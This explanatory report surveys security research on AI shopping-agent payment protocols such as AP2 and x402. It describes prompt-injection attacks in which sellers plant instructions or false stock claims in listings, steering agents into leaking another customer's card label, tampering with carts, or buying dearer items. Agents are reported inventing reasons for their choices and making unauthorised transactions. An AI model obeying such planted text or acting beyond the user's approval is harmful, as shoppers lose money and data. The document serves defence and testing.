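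The remedy here is to accept risk data only inside the signed mandate, or in a signed statement from an authorised source such as the trusted surface. AP2's documentation already lists the field as part of the payment mandate and describes its contents as signals that the trusted surface collects, so the fault seems to lie more in the sample code than in the protocol, although developers do copy sample code. The card issuer might also stop the payment based on its own fraud score, which the testbed did not include.

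The protocol downgrade can undo the improvements in version 0.2. Before the purchase begins, an attacker answers the assistant's search for the shop with an address that differs from the genuine one by a single character. If the assistant's software accepts a near match, it connects to a system that supports only version 0.1, and the purchase loses the newer protection against replay. The assistant can prevent this by requiring an exact match and abandoning the purchase if there isn't one.

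Aviv and colleagues also wrote a scanner that searches AP2 software for these threats. On their own testbed, it found every threat they tested for in the deployment with a shared MCP server, but it missed poisoned context in the deployment with teams of agents. A shop's auditors will probably struggle to find poisoned context too, since the scanner's own developers couldn't detect it reliably where they knew it was present.

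### What a proof would add

Formal analysis aims to rule out whole classes of attack, including attacks that a list of threats might miss. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a program named Tamarin to model AP2, x402, the Agentic Commerce Protocol and a protocol called MPP. This description comes from *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a study of mandates paid in stablecoins.

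Tamarin takes a description of a protocol's messages and a property that should always hold. It considers every possible run, with any number of purchases going on at once, against an attacker who can typically read, block and alter messages but cannot break the cryptography. It produces either a proof that the property holds or a run in which it fails. Sometimes the search never ends, and it produces neither.

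A natural property for AP2 would be that whenever the processor accepts a payment for hash h, the shopper has approved either h itself or limits that the order satisfies. A stricter version would also require a separate approval for each payment. Under version 0.1, the assistant that retries after a timeout violates the stricter property because one approval leads to two payments.

A proof covers only what is in the model. Aviv and colleagues point out that Tamarin will miss the attacks they demonstrated if the model includes the signed documents but leaves out how the agent arrived at them. A modeller could cover all possible injected text by letting the attacker dictate everything the agent does. Even then, the $80 camera would satisfy both properties, because the user approved a limit of $80. No message records what she actually wanted, so Tamarin cannot check the purchase against it.

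### Two neighbouring schemes

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, is built around the checkout. An agent negotiates a cart, a payment token is used for the purchase, and Stripe settles the payment, according to BlindPay's *AP2 vs ACP vs x402* (2026). In December 2025, Stripe introduced tokens that let an agent start a purchase without exposing the buyer's card details, according to Skyfire's *The Trust Gap in AI Agent Payments*. BlindPay and Skyfire are both vendors. An assistant that never has the card number cannot leak it, even if a web page misleads it. But hiding the card number does not show what the buyer asked for, and mandates address that gap. The protocol's document on delegated payment was still a draft when You and colleagues cited it in November 2026.

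Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is closer to AP2. It produces proof of what the user authorised, which Louck, Dvir and Stulman believe helps settle disputes but does not prevent bad purchases. AP2 does some of both, since a credential provider can refuse a payment that exceeds the limit. The two could complement each other, because AP2's specification leaves disputes to others and Mastercard runs a card network that has to handle them.

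### How often any of this happens

AP2 helps to enforce the cap on each purchase in the sceptics' formula for expected loss. The demonstrations show that p, the chance of an unwanted purchase, is above zero in a testbed where the researchers chose the software, the merchant's text and the user's response. Neither the demonstrations nor a proof can establish the value of p for real shoppers.

Counting the conditions an attack requires doesn't show how likely it is, either. The camera attack needs a loosened safeguard, a misleading catalogue and a misleading quotation. If, for illustration, each occurred independently in one purchase in ten, all three would coincide in one in a thousand. But a dishonest merchant supplies both the catalogue and the quotation, so the attack could get past the agents in one in ten of the purchases he targets. The user must still approve the $80, and how often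 users would do so is also unknown.

Shops and banks could estimate p by comparing how often customers reject purchases made by agents with how often they reject purchases they made themselves. AP2 would make this easier than usual, because the hash in each payment mandate links the payment to the exact order and, through the order, to the limits the customer approved. Someone would first have to deploy the protocol and keep the checkout mandates.

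## Protocol analysis and blockchain records: stablecoin payments by agents

Banks and card networks keep their payment records private, but anyone can read the payments on a public blockchain. Researchers can therefore compare a protocol's design with how it is used, as they have for x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released in May 2025 to let software pay for web resources. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 150 million x402 transactions worth over $40 million, an average of roughly 27 cents each. The blockchain records do not show whether a payer was an AI agent or an ordinary program.

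Nearly all of these payments use the stablecoin USDC, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. A program on the blockchain, called the token contract, records the balances and applies the transfer rules.

### How an agent pays for a web page

Suppose a shoe-testing site charges one cent for a lab report, and a shopper's assistant wants the report before it chooses a pair.

1. The assistant requests the report. The site's server replies with the web status code 402, "Payment Required", and its terms: the amount, the token, the blockchain, the account to pay and a time limit.
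2. The assistant's wallet signs a transfer authorization. This contains the payer, the payee, the amount, a start and end time, and a nonce. The assistant repeats its request with the authorization attached.
3. The server forwards the authorization to a facilitator, a company that handles blockchain payments for merchants. The facilitator checks the signature, the terms and the payer's balance.
4. If the checks pass, the server prepares the report and asks the facilitator to settle the payment.
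5. The facilitator submits the authorization to the token contract and pays the transaction fee. The contract verifies the signature and the times, marks the nonce as used and moves one cent to the site.
6. The server sends the report.

Card payments also separate checking from settlement, but a bank is responsible for both steps. The card issuer checks for available credit and signs of fraud, then sets the money aside until the merchant collects it. If the agent has a card token limited to one merchant and one amount, the issuer can refuse any other payment. The issuer can also reverse a charge after a dispute.

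The check in step 3 of x402 does not reserve the payer's funds, so the payer can spend them elsewhere before step 5. After step 5, the transfer is effectively irreversible, and any refund depends on the merchant. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that other companies have begun to offer refund and escrow services on top of x402.

### What the signature lets its holder do

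AP2 has an extension for paying through x402, so a signed mandate can name the shop, the order, the amount and the facilitator. But the token contract enforces only the fields that the wallet signs. You, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Unbound*, call the difference the authority gap. Let A be the set of payment histories that the mandate allows, and H the set that someone holding the signature can make the blockchain accept. The authority gap is

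H \ A,

meaning everything in H that is not in A.

Suppose the site sells reports on two pairs of shoes for one cent each, and the assistant signs a payment for the first report. The authorization does not mention either report, so anyone holding it can attach it to a request for the second, which is called order substitution. A server that checks only the payee and the amount will accept the authorization.

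The authorization doesn't name the facilitator either. A company that filters the site's traffic could copy the authorization and submit it first. The site would receive its cent, but the facilitator's attempt would fail because the nonce had been used. The site would then treat the payment as failed and withhold the report, even though the shopper had paid for it. The company that interfered would gain nothing and would pay the transaction fee.

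You and colleagues consider nine kinds of violation:

| Violation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Wrong payee | The money goes to someone other than the merchant |
| Overdraw | One transfer exceeds the approved amount |
| Excess total | Several transfers together exceed it |
| Late payment | A transfer happens after the mandate expires |
| Undesignated redeemer | Someone other than the chosen facilitator triggers the payment |
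| Order substitution | The merchant accepts the payment for a different order at the same price |
| Wrong chain | The signature works on another blockchain |
| Leftover authority | The holder can take more money after the approved payment |
| Ignored cancellation | A payment goes through after the payer has cancelled |

The list does not cover the whole gap. If a mandate allows one payment of $10 and the wallet grants an allowance of $10, the holder can take two payments of $5. This breaks none of the nine rules, but the mandate does not allow it.

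You et al. worked out from the specifications which violations were possible in 12 configurations (ways for a wallet to authorize a payment). They then copied contract code running on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, to a local machine and attempted each violation there. They wrote the contracts for three of the configurations themselves. Of the 108 combinations of configuration and violation, they excluded two that did not apply and tested the other 106 with 300 randomly generated mandates each, for a total of 31,800 trials.

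Every trial matched the prediction. Within each combination all 300 mandates gave the same result, so the evidence amounts to 106 successful checks, as the paper acknowledges. One failed attack doesn't prove that no other attack would work, and the same people wrote the predictions and the attacks. The results for seven of the configurations show how much depends on the choice:

| How the wallet authorizes the payment | Violations left open |
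|---|---|
| Unlimited allowance | Wrong payee, overdraw, excess total, late payment, order substitution, leftover authority |
| Allowance for the exact amount | Wrong payee, late payment, order substitution |
| x402's usual signed transfer | Undesignated redeemer, order substitution |
| The same transfer, with a hash of the mandate as its nonce | Undesignated redeemer |
| Transfer that only the payee can submit | Order substitution |
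| Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol | None of the nine |
| Mandatelock | None of the nine |

x402's usual method is much safer than an allowance, which a compromised facilitator could send to its own account. Order substitution is also easy to prevent. Wallets normally pick a random nonce, but they can use a hash of the mandate instead, which the merchant can recompute from its own quote. This adds nothing to the transaction fee. A merchant can also prevent it by recording which nonce arrived with which request.

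### What the records on Base show

You et al. sampled 60 short periods on Base between 4 May and 16 November 2026 to find out which methods people use. The sample contained 26,653 USDC payments made with signed authorizations, and 98.7% of them used a path open to anyone holding the signature. Most of these were direct transfers of the usual x402 kind, while 11.9% of the sample went through a single contract that batches payments but uses the same kind of transfer. Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol, which closes both gaps, accounted for 0.5%.

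The 98.7% figure measures exposure, not how much money thieves could have taken. The wallet signs the payee and the amount, so someone who copies an authorization cannot send the money to himself, but he can submit the payment early, delay it or try to use it for another order at the same price. Someone who steals the wallet's private key can take the money, since he can sign new transfers.

The opportunities for delay were usually short. At the moment of payment, the median authorization had 296 seconds left before it expired, though 0.6% had more than 30 days. Opportunities for confusion between orders were common. In a comparison limited to the first 20 seconds of each period, 40.1% of payments matched another payment in payer, payee and amount and had an overlapping validity period. A merchant who checks only the payee and the amount can't tell such payments apart. You and colleagues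 could not see how many merchants check more than this and did not observe anyone exploiting either gap.

The payments were also small, with a median of $0.0055 (about half a cent) and 99% below a dollar. These figures cover only the sampled periods on one blockchain, and busier periods influence them more because every payment has equal weight.

### Mandatelock and the missing merchant

Preventing an undesignated party from submitting a payment is harder than preventing order substitution. USDC offers a second kind of transfer that only the payee named in the signed authorization can submit, but most merchants in x402 want the facilitator to submit the payment. An ordinary merchant account contains no program that could submit the transfer during the facilitator's transaction, and naming the facilitator as payee would send the money to the facilitator instead of the merchant.

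You and colleagues' solution, Mandatelock, is a small contract that receives the money and immediately passes it on:

1. The wallet software hashes the full mandate, including the merchant, the order, the amount, the time limits and the facilitator. It uses the hash as the nonce and signs a transfer to the Mandatelock contract.
2. The facilitator sends the contract the mandate and the signature.
3. The contract checks the token, the time and that the caller is the chosen facilitator. It then recomputes the hash and asks the token contract for the money.
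4. The token contract verifies the signature. If anyone has changed the mandate, the hash differs and the transfer fails.
5. Mandatelock checks that it has received the exact amount, forwards it to the merchant and records the order. If any step fails, the whole transaction has no effect.

In tests on the deployed USDC code, Mandatelock rejected all 10,800 altered mandates. Of the 1,200 unaltered ones, it accepted the 233 submitted by a permitted caller at a permitted time and rejected the rest. You et al. also prove that the contract enforces the mandate, assuming the cryptography holds, the token behaves as specified and the wallet software hashes the mandate the user approved.

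The last condition matters because the user can no longer see whom she is paying. The signed payee is now the Mandatelock contract, so a standard wallet displays the contract's address. You and colleagues found that MetaMask, a widely used wallet, showed the merchant's address for a direct payment but the contract's address for a Mandatelock payment. Changing the order changed only the nonce, which looks like a random string. Even a careful shopper could therefore approve a payment to the wrong merchant, and the contract would enforce it. Wallets could fix this by reading the mandate, recomputing the hash and displaying the merchant and the order. A merchant could also run its own receiving contract, so that the wallet would display the merchant's own address.

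Mandatelock uses 25% more gas, the unit in which blockchains measure transaction costs, than a transfer that only the payee can submit. At November prices, the extra gas cost $0.00018, which the facilitator pays. For a median payment of $0.0055, this raises the total fee from 13% to 16% of the payment.

If a failure loses the full price of the purchase, Mandatelock recovers its cost on the median payment, about half a cent, only if it prevents a failure in more than about one payment in 30. That would be a remarkably high rate. For a $1 payment, one in 5,500 is enough. Nobody has measured the actual rate.

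### Who loses when an attack works

The authority gap concerns what happens to a signature after the wallet creates it. Other weaknesses lie in the servers and facilitators that handle the signature. Ling and colleagues tested Coinbase's official software and a live service from Thirdweb, another payment company. In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) tested software kits and several live endpoints on a test network. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators that together handle 99% of x402 transactions.

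| Attack | Who loses | Shown by | Repair reported in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider submits the payment first | Payer | Li and colleagues | Reported to Coinbase, no fix given |
| A misleading listing attracts the agent to a bad seller | Payer | Li and colleagues | Reported to Coinbase, no fix given |
| A customer sends one payment with many requests | Merchant | Li and colleagues, Ling and colleagues | Partial fix on the Solana blockchain |
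| The server delivers before the payment is final | Merchant | Li and colleagues | Merchants can wait longer |
| A cache gives a paid page to people who haven't paid | Merchant | Li and colleagues | Merchants can forbid caching |
| A customer pays for one item and takes another | Merchant | Ling and colleagues | Reported to Coinbase and Thirdweb, no fix given |
| Several requests overdraw one spending cap | Merchant | Ling and colleagues | Reported to Coinbase and Thirdweb, no fix given |
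| Requests arrive faster than the facilitator can settle them | Merchant | Ling and colleagues | Reported to Coinbase and Thirdweb, no fix given |
| Payment data contain a hidden instruction | Facilitator | Wang and colleagues | Vendor was deploying a fix |

Li and colleagues confirmed the first attack against a live endpoint on the test network. When they submitted a copied authorization themselves, the payer's test money went to the merchant, but the server still returned "Payment Required". The path for this attack was still in general use in November, according to the records from Base.

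Merchants risk delivering several responses for one payment, mainly because a server may answer many requests before the first payment settles. The token contract accepts each nonce only once, so the merchant is paid only once. Li and colleagues sent 1,000 simultaneous copies of one payment to a test endpoint. In their most successful round, it delivered 248 responses and collected one payment. Ling and colleagues had less success with Coinbase's own facilitator. They sent 20 simultaneous requests in each of 50 rounds and got a second delivery in 6% of the rounds.

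The fix is for the server to record the nonce in one indivisible step before it answers, much as a ledger reserves part of a shared budget. This stopped the duplicates in Li and colleagues' tests. The partial fix on Solana keeps a 120-second record of payments in progress.

In Ling and colleagues' test of item substitution, a payment for one item bought a different item at the same price in all 100 rounds. None of Coinbase's four official software kits reliably checked which item the payment was for. The merchant still receives the right price, so the harm is small unless the second item is restricted in some other way, such as being sold out or reserved for approved customers.

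The overdraft affects services whose price is unknown in advance, such as AI answers billed by length. The payer signs a cap, and the merchant later collects the actual cost. Ling and colleagues set a cap of one cent and sent 50 requests to Thirdweb's service at once. The service checked each request against the full cap, so it accepted all 50 and delivered answers worth 4.7 cents. It collected payment for only four of them, about a tenth of a cent in total. The flight agent and hotel agent could overspend their £600 budget in the same way.

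There is weaker evidence that servers lose payments by delivering before those payments are final. Li and colleagues simulated this and found that a server could lose up to 5.18% of its payments. However, they assumed a 5% chance of the blockchain reversing its latest entries, and they saw no such reversal on the public test network.

One of Ling and colleagues' results is a limit on pricing that better software cannot remove. Some AI models do hidden reasoning that the customer never sees but the merchant has to pay for. Let C_min and C_max be the lowest and highest cost of producing the same visible answer. If the merchant charges a price P based only on that answer, it overcharges the cheapest customer by a factor of P / C_min and undercharges the most expensive one by a factor of C_max / P. Multiplied together, these give

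(P / C_min) × (C_max / P) = C_max / C_min,

whatever the price. If costs range from 1 cent to 16 cents, the best compromise is 4 cents, which is wrong by a factor of four in both directions. An attacker can write questions that always cost 16. The merchant could charge for the hidden reasoning, but the customer would then have to trust the merchant's count.

Wang and colleagues found that every facilitator they tested broke at least one of eight security rules, with 49 violations in all. In the most serious case, a facilitator used its own account to carry out an instruction hidden in the payment data, so an attacker could have taken the facilitator's funds. The vendors, including Coinbase, acknowledged the problems and adopted mitigations, though some fixes were still in progress in July 2026. A flaw at a large facilitator can affect many merchants at once. In You and colleagues' sample,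 Coinbase's facilitator submitted 92.5% of the payments they could attribute to x402.

Merchants' losses from this attack are unclear because the blockchain does not record unpaid deliveries. Ling and colleagues found no duplicate nonces there, but one would expect none even if someone were using the attack. However, they cite a public bug report in which four of five simultaneous requests received the same proof of payment, so the fault has occurred outside researchers' tests.

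### Paid for, but not delivered

A merchant can avoid most of these losses by delivering only after the payment is final. But the payer then bears the risk, because she has paid irreversibly and received nothing yet. A card payment largely avoids this tradeoff, since the issuer can hold the money while the merchant delivers and return it if the merchant does not.

*SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of the field. The survey covers the discovery, authorization, execution and accounting stages of a payment, and finds that systems mostly treat a payment as finished once the transfer succeeds. The blockchain records that the assistant paid a cent, but only the site's or the assistant's own logs may show whether it received the lab report, and someone has to match those logs to the payment afterwards.

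*A402* (2026) proposes making a payment final only when the merchant releases a secret that depends on having run the service. This would stop a merchant from taking the money and doing nothing, but the shoe-testing site could still sell a report full of invented measurements, since a program can run correctly on false data.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a shared record of each purchase, from what the buyer asked for to evidence of what she received. This would help in a dispute if both sides accepted the evidence, but it would also reveal more about what people buy and from whom. Someone would still have to judge whether the report was any good, and at $15 an hour, one minute of that person's time costs as much as 45 median payments on Base. For purchases this small, an agent would do better to stop buying from a seller after one bad report, although the seller can return under a new name.

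## Experiments: sellers who steer a buyer's agent with text

Mandates and payment authorizations record what an agent chose, but not the product descriptions and web pages that led to the choice. Sellers write much of that text. Researchers measure how easily it steers an agent by building test shops, planting misleading text in the listings and counting how often the agent makes the choice the seller wants. If they also run the same purchases without the planted text, they can see how much it changed the agent's choices in that set-up.

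Debi and Zhu (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, published the first prompt injection tests against AP2. They built a shopping system on the protocol and ran all its agents on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The user always wanted new basketball shoes. In the Branded Whisper attack, a seller's product description claims a brand partnership and contains an instruction for the merchant's agent to rank that product first. The agent complied, although other shoes better suited the user's request for outdoor use, and it invented a reason for its ranking. In the Vault Whisper attack, a dishonest user types text that makes the wallet's agent return another customer's data.

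Louck, Dvir and Stulman, who later extended these attacks, note in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* that the evaluation consisted of ten trials of this one task and had no benign baseline (attack-free trials for comparison). Debi and Zhu did observe the merchant's agent without the injected text, and it correctly favoured outdoor shoes. Their tests show that both attacks are possible, but ten trials are too few to estimate precisely how often they succeed. If an attack worked in five of ten trials, for example, its true success rate could be anywhere between about 24% and 76%.

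### Three ways to mislead a shopping agent

Louck and colleagues developed these attacks much further. They assume that the user, her shopping agent and her wallet are honest. The seller has passed an identity check and controls its product descriptions, the order of its products and the carts it signs. It can't change the user's request, the wallet or the model. The researchers ran the unmodified sample code for AP2 version 0.2 on their own computer, with a wallet that held accounts for 51 fictional customers.

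Their Vault Whisper attack moves the injected text from the user's message to a product description. The text instructs the agent to look up a second customer's payment methods as well as its own user's. The attack counts as a success if the agent receives the label of the victim's card, such as the brand and last four digits, from the wallet. The label does not include the full card number, but one customer's agent should not be able to read it from another customer's account.

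In this version of Branded Whisper, the seller uses text to instruct the agent to tamper with the cart. The text may be an instruction to add an item, raise the price or pay a different account, or it may promote the seller's product or demote a competitor's.

In Selection Whisper, the seller presents claims as fact instead of giving the agent instructions. For example, the seller says that the cheaper of two suitable products is no longer available and that a more expensive one has replaced it. The agent acts on these claims and recommends the more expensive product.

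| Attack | Model | Trials | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% | 79–96% |
| Branded Whisper | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% | 42–69% |
| Selection Whisper | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% | 63–81% |

These are small, cheap models. AP2's sample agents use Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by default, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is the successor to that model. Selection Whisper succeeded against the older model in only 23.3% of trials, so the three headline rates do not all describe the same agent.

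Louck and colleagues rewrote the attack texts twice, keeping the model and the scoring the same. Vault Whisper's success rate rose from 32% to 60% and then 90%, and Branded Whisper's from 14% to 34% and then 56%. The final rates therefore apply to a seller who has practised. It is fair to assume a determined fraudster would practise, since they can download the same sample code, but a seller's first attempt would probably do worse.

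AP2 lets a mandate limit the payee and the amount, but the sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves those limits empty, which made some of the tampering easier. Louck and colleagues applied the limits used by another AP2 sample to tampering attempts that had succeeded across 27 models. A list of allowed payees stopped all 634 redirected payments, and a cap at the requested price stopped all 534 inflated ones. Neither limit stopped any of the 597 unrequested extra items, because the total stayed the same.

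### No order to refuse

Developers train models to ignore instructions in web pages and other outside material. This can work against Vault Whisper and Branded Whisper, because orders to the reader are out of place in a product description. But a statement about stock is normal there, and if the cheaper shoe really has gone out of production, a good assistant should recommend its successor.

Louck and colleagues tried to promote the same kind of product with instructions and with false claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed an instruction in 7 of 90 scenarios but acted on a false claim in 9 of 32. This comparison is rough because the scenarios differed. Across 27 models from six organisations, the false claim succeeded 71.8% of the time.

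The cart doesn't reveal the deception either. It contains a product the shop displayed, at the displayed price, and the money goes to the right seller. In a test of 68 carts from successful Selection Whisper attacks, all 68 passed structural checks, as they should have, since nothing in them was inconsistent.

The attack does not depend on AP2. In uAgents, an unrelated system for autonomous agents, the false claim switched the choice to the more expensive product in all 30 trials. In CoralOS, a marketplace coordinator, it did so in 29 of 30. Without the claim, neither system chose the more expensive product in any of 30 trials, which is the clearest evidence that the claim caused the switch.

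Louck and colleagues also tried it on Google's own consumer assistant. When they pasted their most effective sentence into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When they put the sentence on a web page and had the assistant fetch the page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. Three other wordings worked in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, and a page without any such claim never changed the recommendation. The filter apparently covered what users type but not the pages the assistant fetches, through which a seller's text would normally reach it.

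A more expensive version of the assistant recommended the higher-priced product in 11 of 13 trials. In one of its two refusals, it correctly identified the page as a test of prompt injection, but it accepted the same page's claims in most other trials. This experiment is the closest of these to ordinary use, although the researchers wrote the page and the assistant recommended a product but did not buy it.

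### Will better models solve the problem?

Louck and colleagues tested Selection Whisper on 17 Google models, and it worked on all of them, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. Larger models did not do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell for it 67.1% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 61.9%, while the lowest rate belonged to the little Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. (Gemini 2.5 Pro had at first appeared immune. A limit on the length of its replies had cut them off before the product's name, and the scoring program took this for refusal.)

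In comparison tests of two models from other companies, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recommended the more expensive product in 41.1% of trials and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so in only 1.2%. Claude Opus 5 declined to recommend the unfamiliar, expensive brand, checked availability with the merchant, or suggested a third product.

A model can resist false claims about stock, but a shopper can't assume that a more capable model will. An assistant that distrusted every stock claim, though, would waste time trying to order discontinued shoes, so a full test should also measure how it handles true claims. Asking the merchant whether a product is available is a poor check if the merchant wrote the false claim.

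Progress against injected instructions is much clearer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests using 1,810 attacks collected by the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers who had 15 attempts per scenario succeeded against GPT-6 Astra 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 2.0% attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 in a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Browser agents running Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 test scenarios. Anthropic describes a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust to date on an external benchmark of this kind.

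The claim that better models will solve the problem looks increasingly plausible for attacks that give the agent orders. It isn't proven, since 129 scenarios without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of 2 or 3%, and a seller can rewrite a listing more than 15 times. These tests also only plant instructions in what the agent reads, so they don't measure whether GPT-6 Astra would believe a false claim that a shoe is out of stock.

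Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, found a way of exploiting an agent's caution without giving it any orders. It works like this:

1. A seller states in its listing that a jacket contains no "blizyester". This is true, because the researchers made the substance up.
2. The agent doesn't know the word and searches the web for it.
3. No honest website mentions the substance, so the search finds pages the seller has planted, which link it to disease.
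4. To protect its user, the agent ranks the jacket above competitors whose listings lack the disclaimer.

The researchers gave each model lists of seven beauty products, supplements, jobs or rental homes, and measured how often the listing with the disclaimer reached the top two. When the health warning appeared as a search result, Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable in most categories. GPT-5.4 and the Grok models mostly ranked the listing the same as usual or lower. Each company's stronger model was more likely to search for the unknown word, and therefore more likely to encounter the warning.

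The Claude models in this experiment included Opus 4.8 but not Opus 5, so the result doesn't contradict the 1.2% for Selection Whisper. Still, it suggests that resistance to one kind of false claim may not extend to others.

A developer could tell the agent to ignore anything that looks invented, but the agent would then miss some genuine warnings about unfamiliar ingredients. When Davidson and colleagues asked directly, most models almost always recognised the substance and the warnings as fake. But while ranking products, they almost never pointed out the manipulation, and Opus 4.8 did so in at most 10% of cases. Models also struggle to tell invented concepts from new ones. Given one real concept that had emerged since February 2026 and one fictitious one, even the best model would rate the real one as more real only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

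The weakest part of this evidence is the search, because Davidson and colleagues gave the models a prepared search result instead of planting pages on the web. They argue that such pages would rank highly because nothing else mentions the word, which is plausible but untested.

### Checking the purchase instead of the text

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection). Like Hardy's capabilities, it is meant to leave a tricked agent without the means to do harm, so it does not rely on recognising malicious text. It uses a different check for each attack.

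Vault Whisper works because the sample wallet looks up whatever email address the agent supplies. Under A-VIP, the agent can supply only the identifier of its current session, and the wallet identifies the customer from the login. The wallet returns a token that works once, for one cart and one merchant. A product description can still contain an instruction to fetch someone else's card, but the agent has no way to request it. The researchers used a model checker, a program that explores every state of a small simulated system, to confirm that the design prevents the leak.

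Louck and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary access check at the wallet would also prevent the leak. The 90% success rate is therefore evidence of a missing check in sample code as well as of a model that is easily manipulated. The researchers reported the flaw. When they wrote the paper, the company had accepted it as a bug of moderate severity and was still working on a fix.

Against Branded Whisper, A-VIP saves a copy of each listing when the agent displays it. Before accepting the signed cart, it checks that:

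- every item and price matches the saved copy
- the quantity is no more than the user asked for
- the total equals the sum of the lines
- the money goes to the merchant that displayed the product

Together with a check for reused mandates, this caught all seven kinds of tampering in the test without false alarms. An untampered cart passes because it matches what the shop displayed, however the description is worded. The guarantee depends on an accurate saved copy, so ordinary software has to make that copy, because a hostile agent could save a false one.

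Selection Whisper passes all these checks. What remains is the price. Let p be the price of the chosen product and b the price of the cheapest product that meets the user's stated requirements. If

p > b

and the user has not set a budget, A-VIP asks her to confirm. No program that sees only the cart and the listings can do better, because it can't tell whether the cheaper product is really unavailable.

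The rule flagged all 68 carts corrupted by Selection Whisper. The researchers also tested it on 24 honest requests where the more expensive product was the right choice. It interrupted all 16 requests that had no budget and none of the 8 that had one.

Louck and colleagues conclude that a budget removes the unnecessary prompts without weakening the protection, which seems too generous. Suppose a shopper allows £120 for running shoes, and both a £90 pair and a £112 pair meet her requirements. A seller falsely claims that the £90 pair is gone. The £112 pair is within her budget, so the rule that removes unnecessary prompts also lets this purchase through, and she pays £22 too much. A budget stops the attack only if it is below the price of the more expensive product. It also has no effect when a seller promotes a bad product at the lowest price.

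Asking for confirmation can reduce mistakes when agents do it reliably. OpenAI tested its models on office and browser tasks with ambiguous instructions, then repeated the test with a policy that specified when to ask the user. Unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra overstepped less often to begin with, so its improvement was smaller, from 6.8% to 4.3%. But these tests measured the agents' behaviour, while A-VIP's last check depends on the shopper, who has to doubt a claim that her assistant accepted and may be tired of prompts by then.

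The attacks are available as a benchmark, AP2-WhisperBench, with 1,544 scenarios, including 1,050 harmless controls. Running the 1,440 core scenarios on eight models cost $7.35, so developers have little reason not to test a new version of their agent. Since the scenarios are public, a developer could train a model on them, and a low attack success rate would then be weak evidence that the model resists new attacks.

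### What the other defences cost

Most alternatives try to keep the model from being fooled or to stop it from acting once it has been. The drawbacks listed below for CaMeL, MELON and Task Shield come from Louck and colleagues, who did not test these systems against their own attacks. In the last column, the first and last rows are measured results, and the others are inferred from how each defence works.

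| Defence | How it works | Cost | Effect on a false stock claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns to ignore injected instructions | Falls on the model's developer | Varies from 1.2% to 73.3% success for the attacker |
| CaMeL | Separates the user's instructions from untrusted data | Several percentage points of usefulness | Protects the payment steps, but the claim can still affect the choice |
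| MELON | Runs the agent again and compares the results | Seconds of computing time | Little, if both runs use the same claim |
| Task Shield | A model judges whether each action serves the user's task | About $1 per 1,000 requests | Little, since buying the dearer shoes appears to serve the task |
| A-VIP | Checks the lookup, the cart and the price | About 20 milliseconds | Asks the user, unless she has set a budget |

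Louck and colleagues consider a second run or an extra model too slow or expensive for a payment gateway. They may be right about the gateway, though someone buying shoes for £112 would hardly notice an extra tenth of a cent or a few seconds' delay. But a tenth of a cent would add nearly a fifth to the median stablecoin payment on Base.

Companies can also put safeguards around a model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that safeguards reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% of attempts to 0.5%. In an earlier Anthropic test that gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment, safeguards lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. A shopper's protection may therefore depend as much on the product she uses as on the model inside it. A small shop that builds its own agent on the same model may not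 have these safeguards.

CaMeL gives firmer guarantees against injected instructions, but a seller's false claim can still change which shoes the agent picks. CaMeL tracks where data came from, so a developer could require confirmation whenever a seller's text influenced the choice, but the user would then have to confirm nearly every purchase.

Scanning the text for suspicious wording is a weaker defense. A-VIP includes a scanner as a secondary layer. When two language models kept rewriting the attack texts to get past it, they succeeded in 79% of Branded Whisper cases and 17% of Vault Whisper cases. In a stress test with unusual but harmless text, the scanner wrongly blocked 12% of samples.

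### Where advertising ends and attack begins

A human shopper could also believe the lie about the £90 pair. Neither Louck and colleagues nor Davidson and colleagues tested people on their listings, so their experiments can't show that agents are easier to deceive than people. A person might be more suspicious of a convenient stock shortage, or might just buy the £112 pair.

Text that orders an AI reader to rank a product first is easy to classify, because it gives the shopper no information and has no honest use. A false statement about stock is also easy, because it is deceptive whoever reads it. True statements chosen for their effect on the reader are harder to classify.

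Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured that effect in money. They showed a model two equivalent products and added one sentence to one of them, such as a claim that it was a best-seller. Models tend to favour whichever option comes first, so the product with the sentence appeared first in exactly half of the trials. The researchers then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. If S(g) is the share of trials in which the model picks the product at a price premium of g, the sentence is worth the smallest g for which

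S(g) ≤ ½.

Six of the cues tested had similar effects at equal prices, each winning at least 95% of the time, but their worth in money ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. For a £112 pair of shoes, that is £1.79 to about £24. The experiments covered headphones and coffee machines and mostly used older models such as GPT-4o, so the exact values may not apply to current agents.

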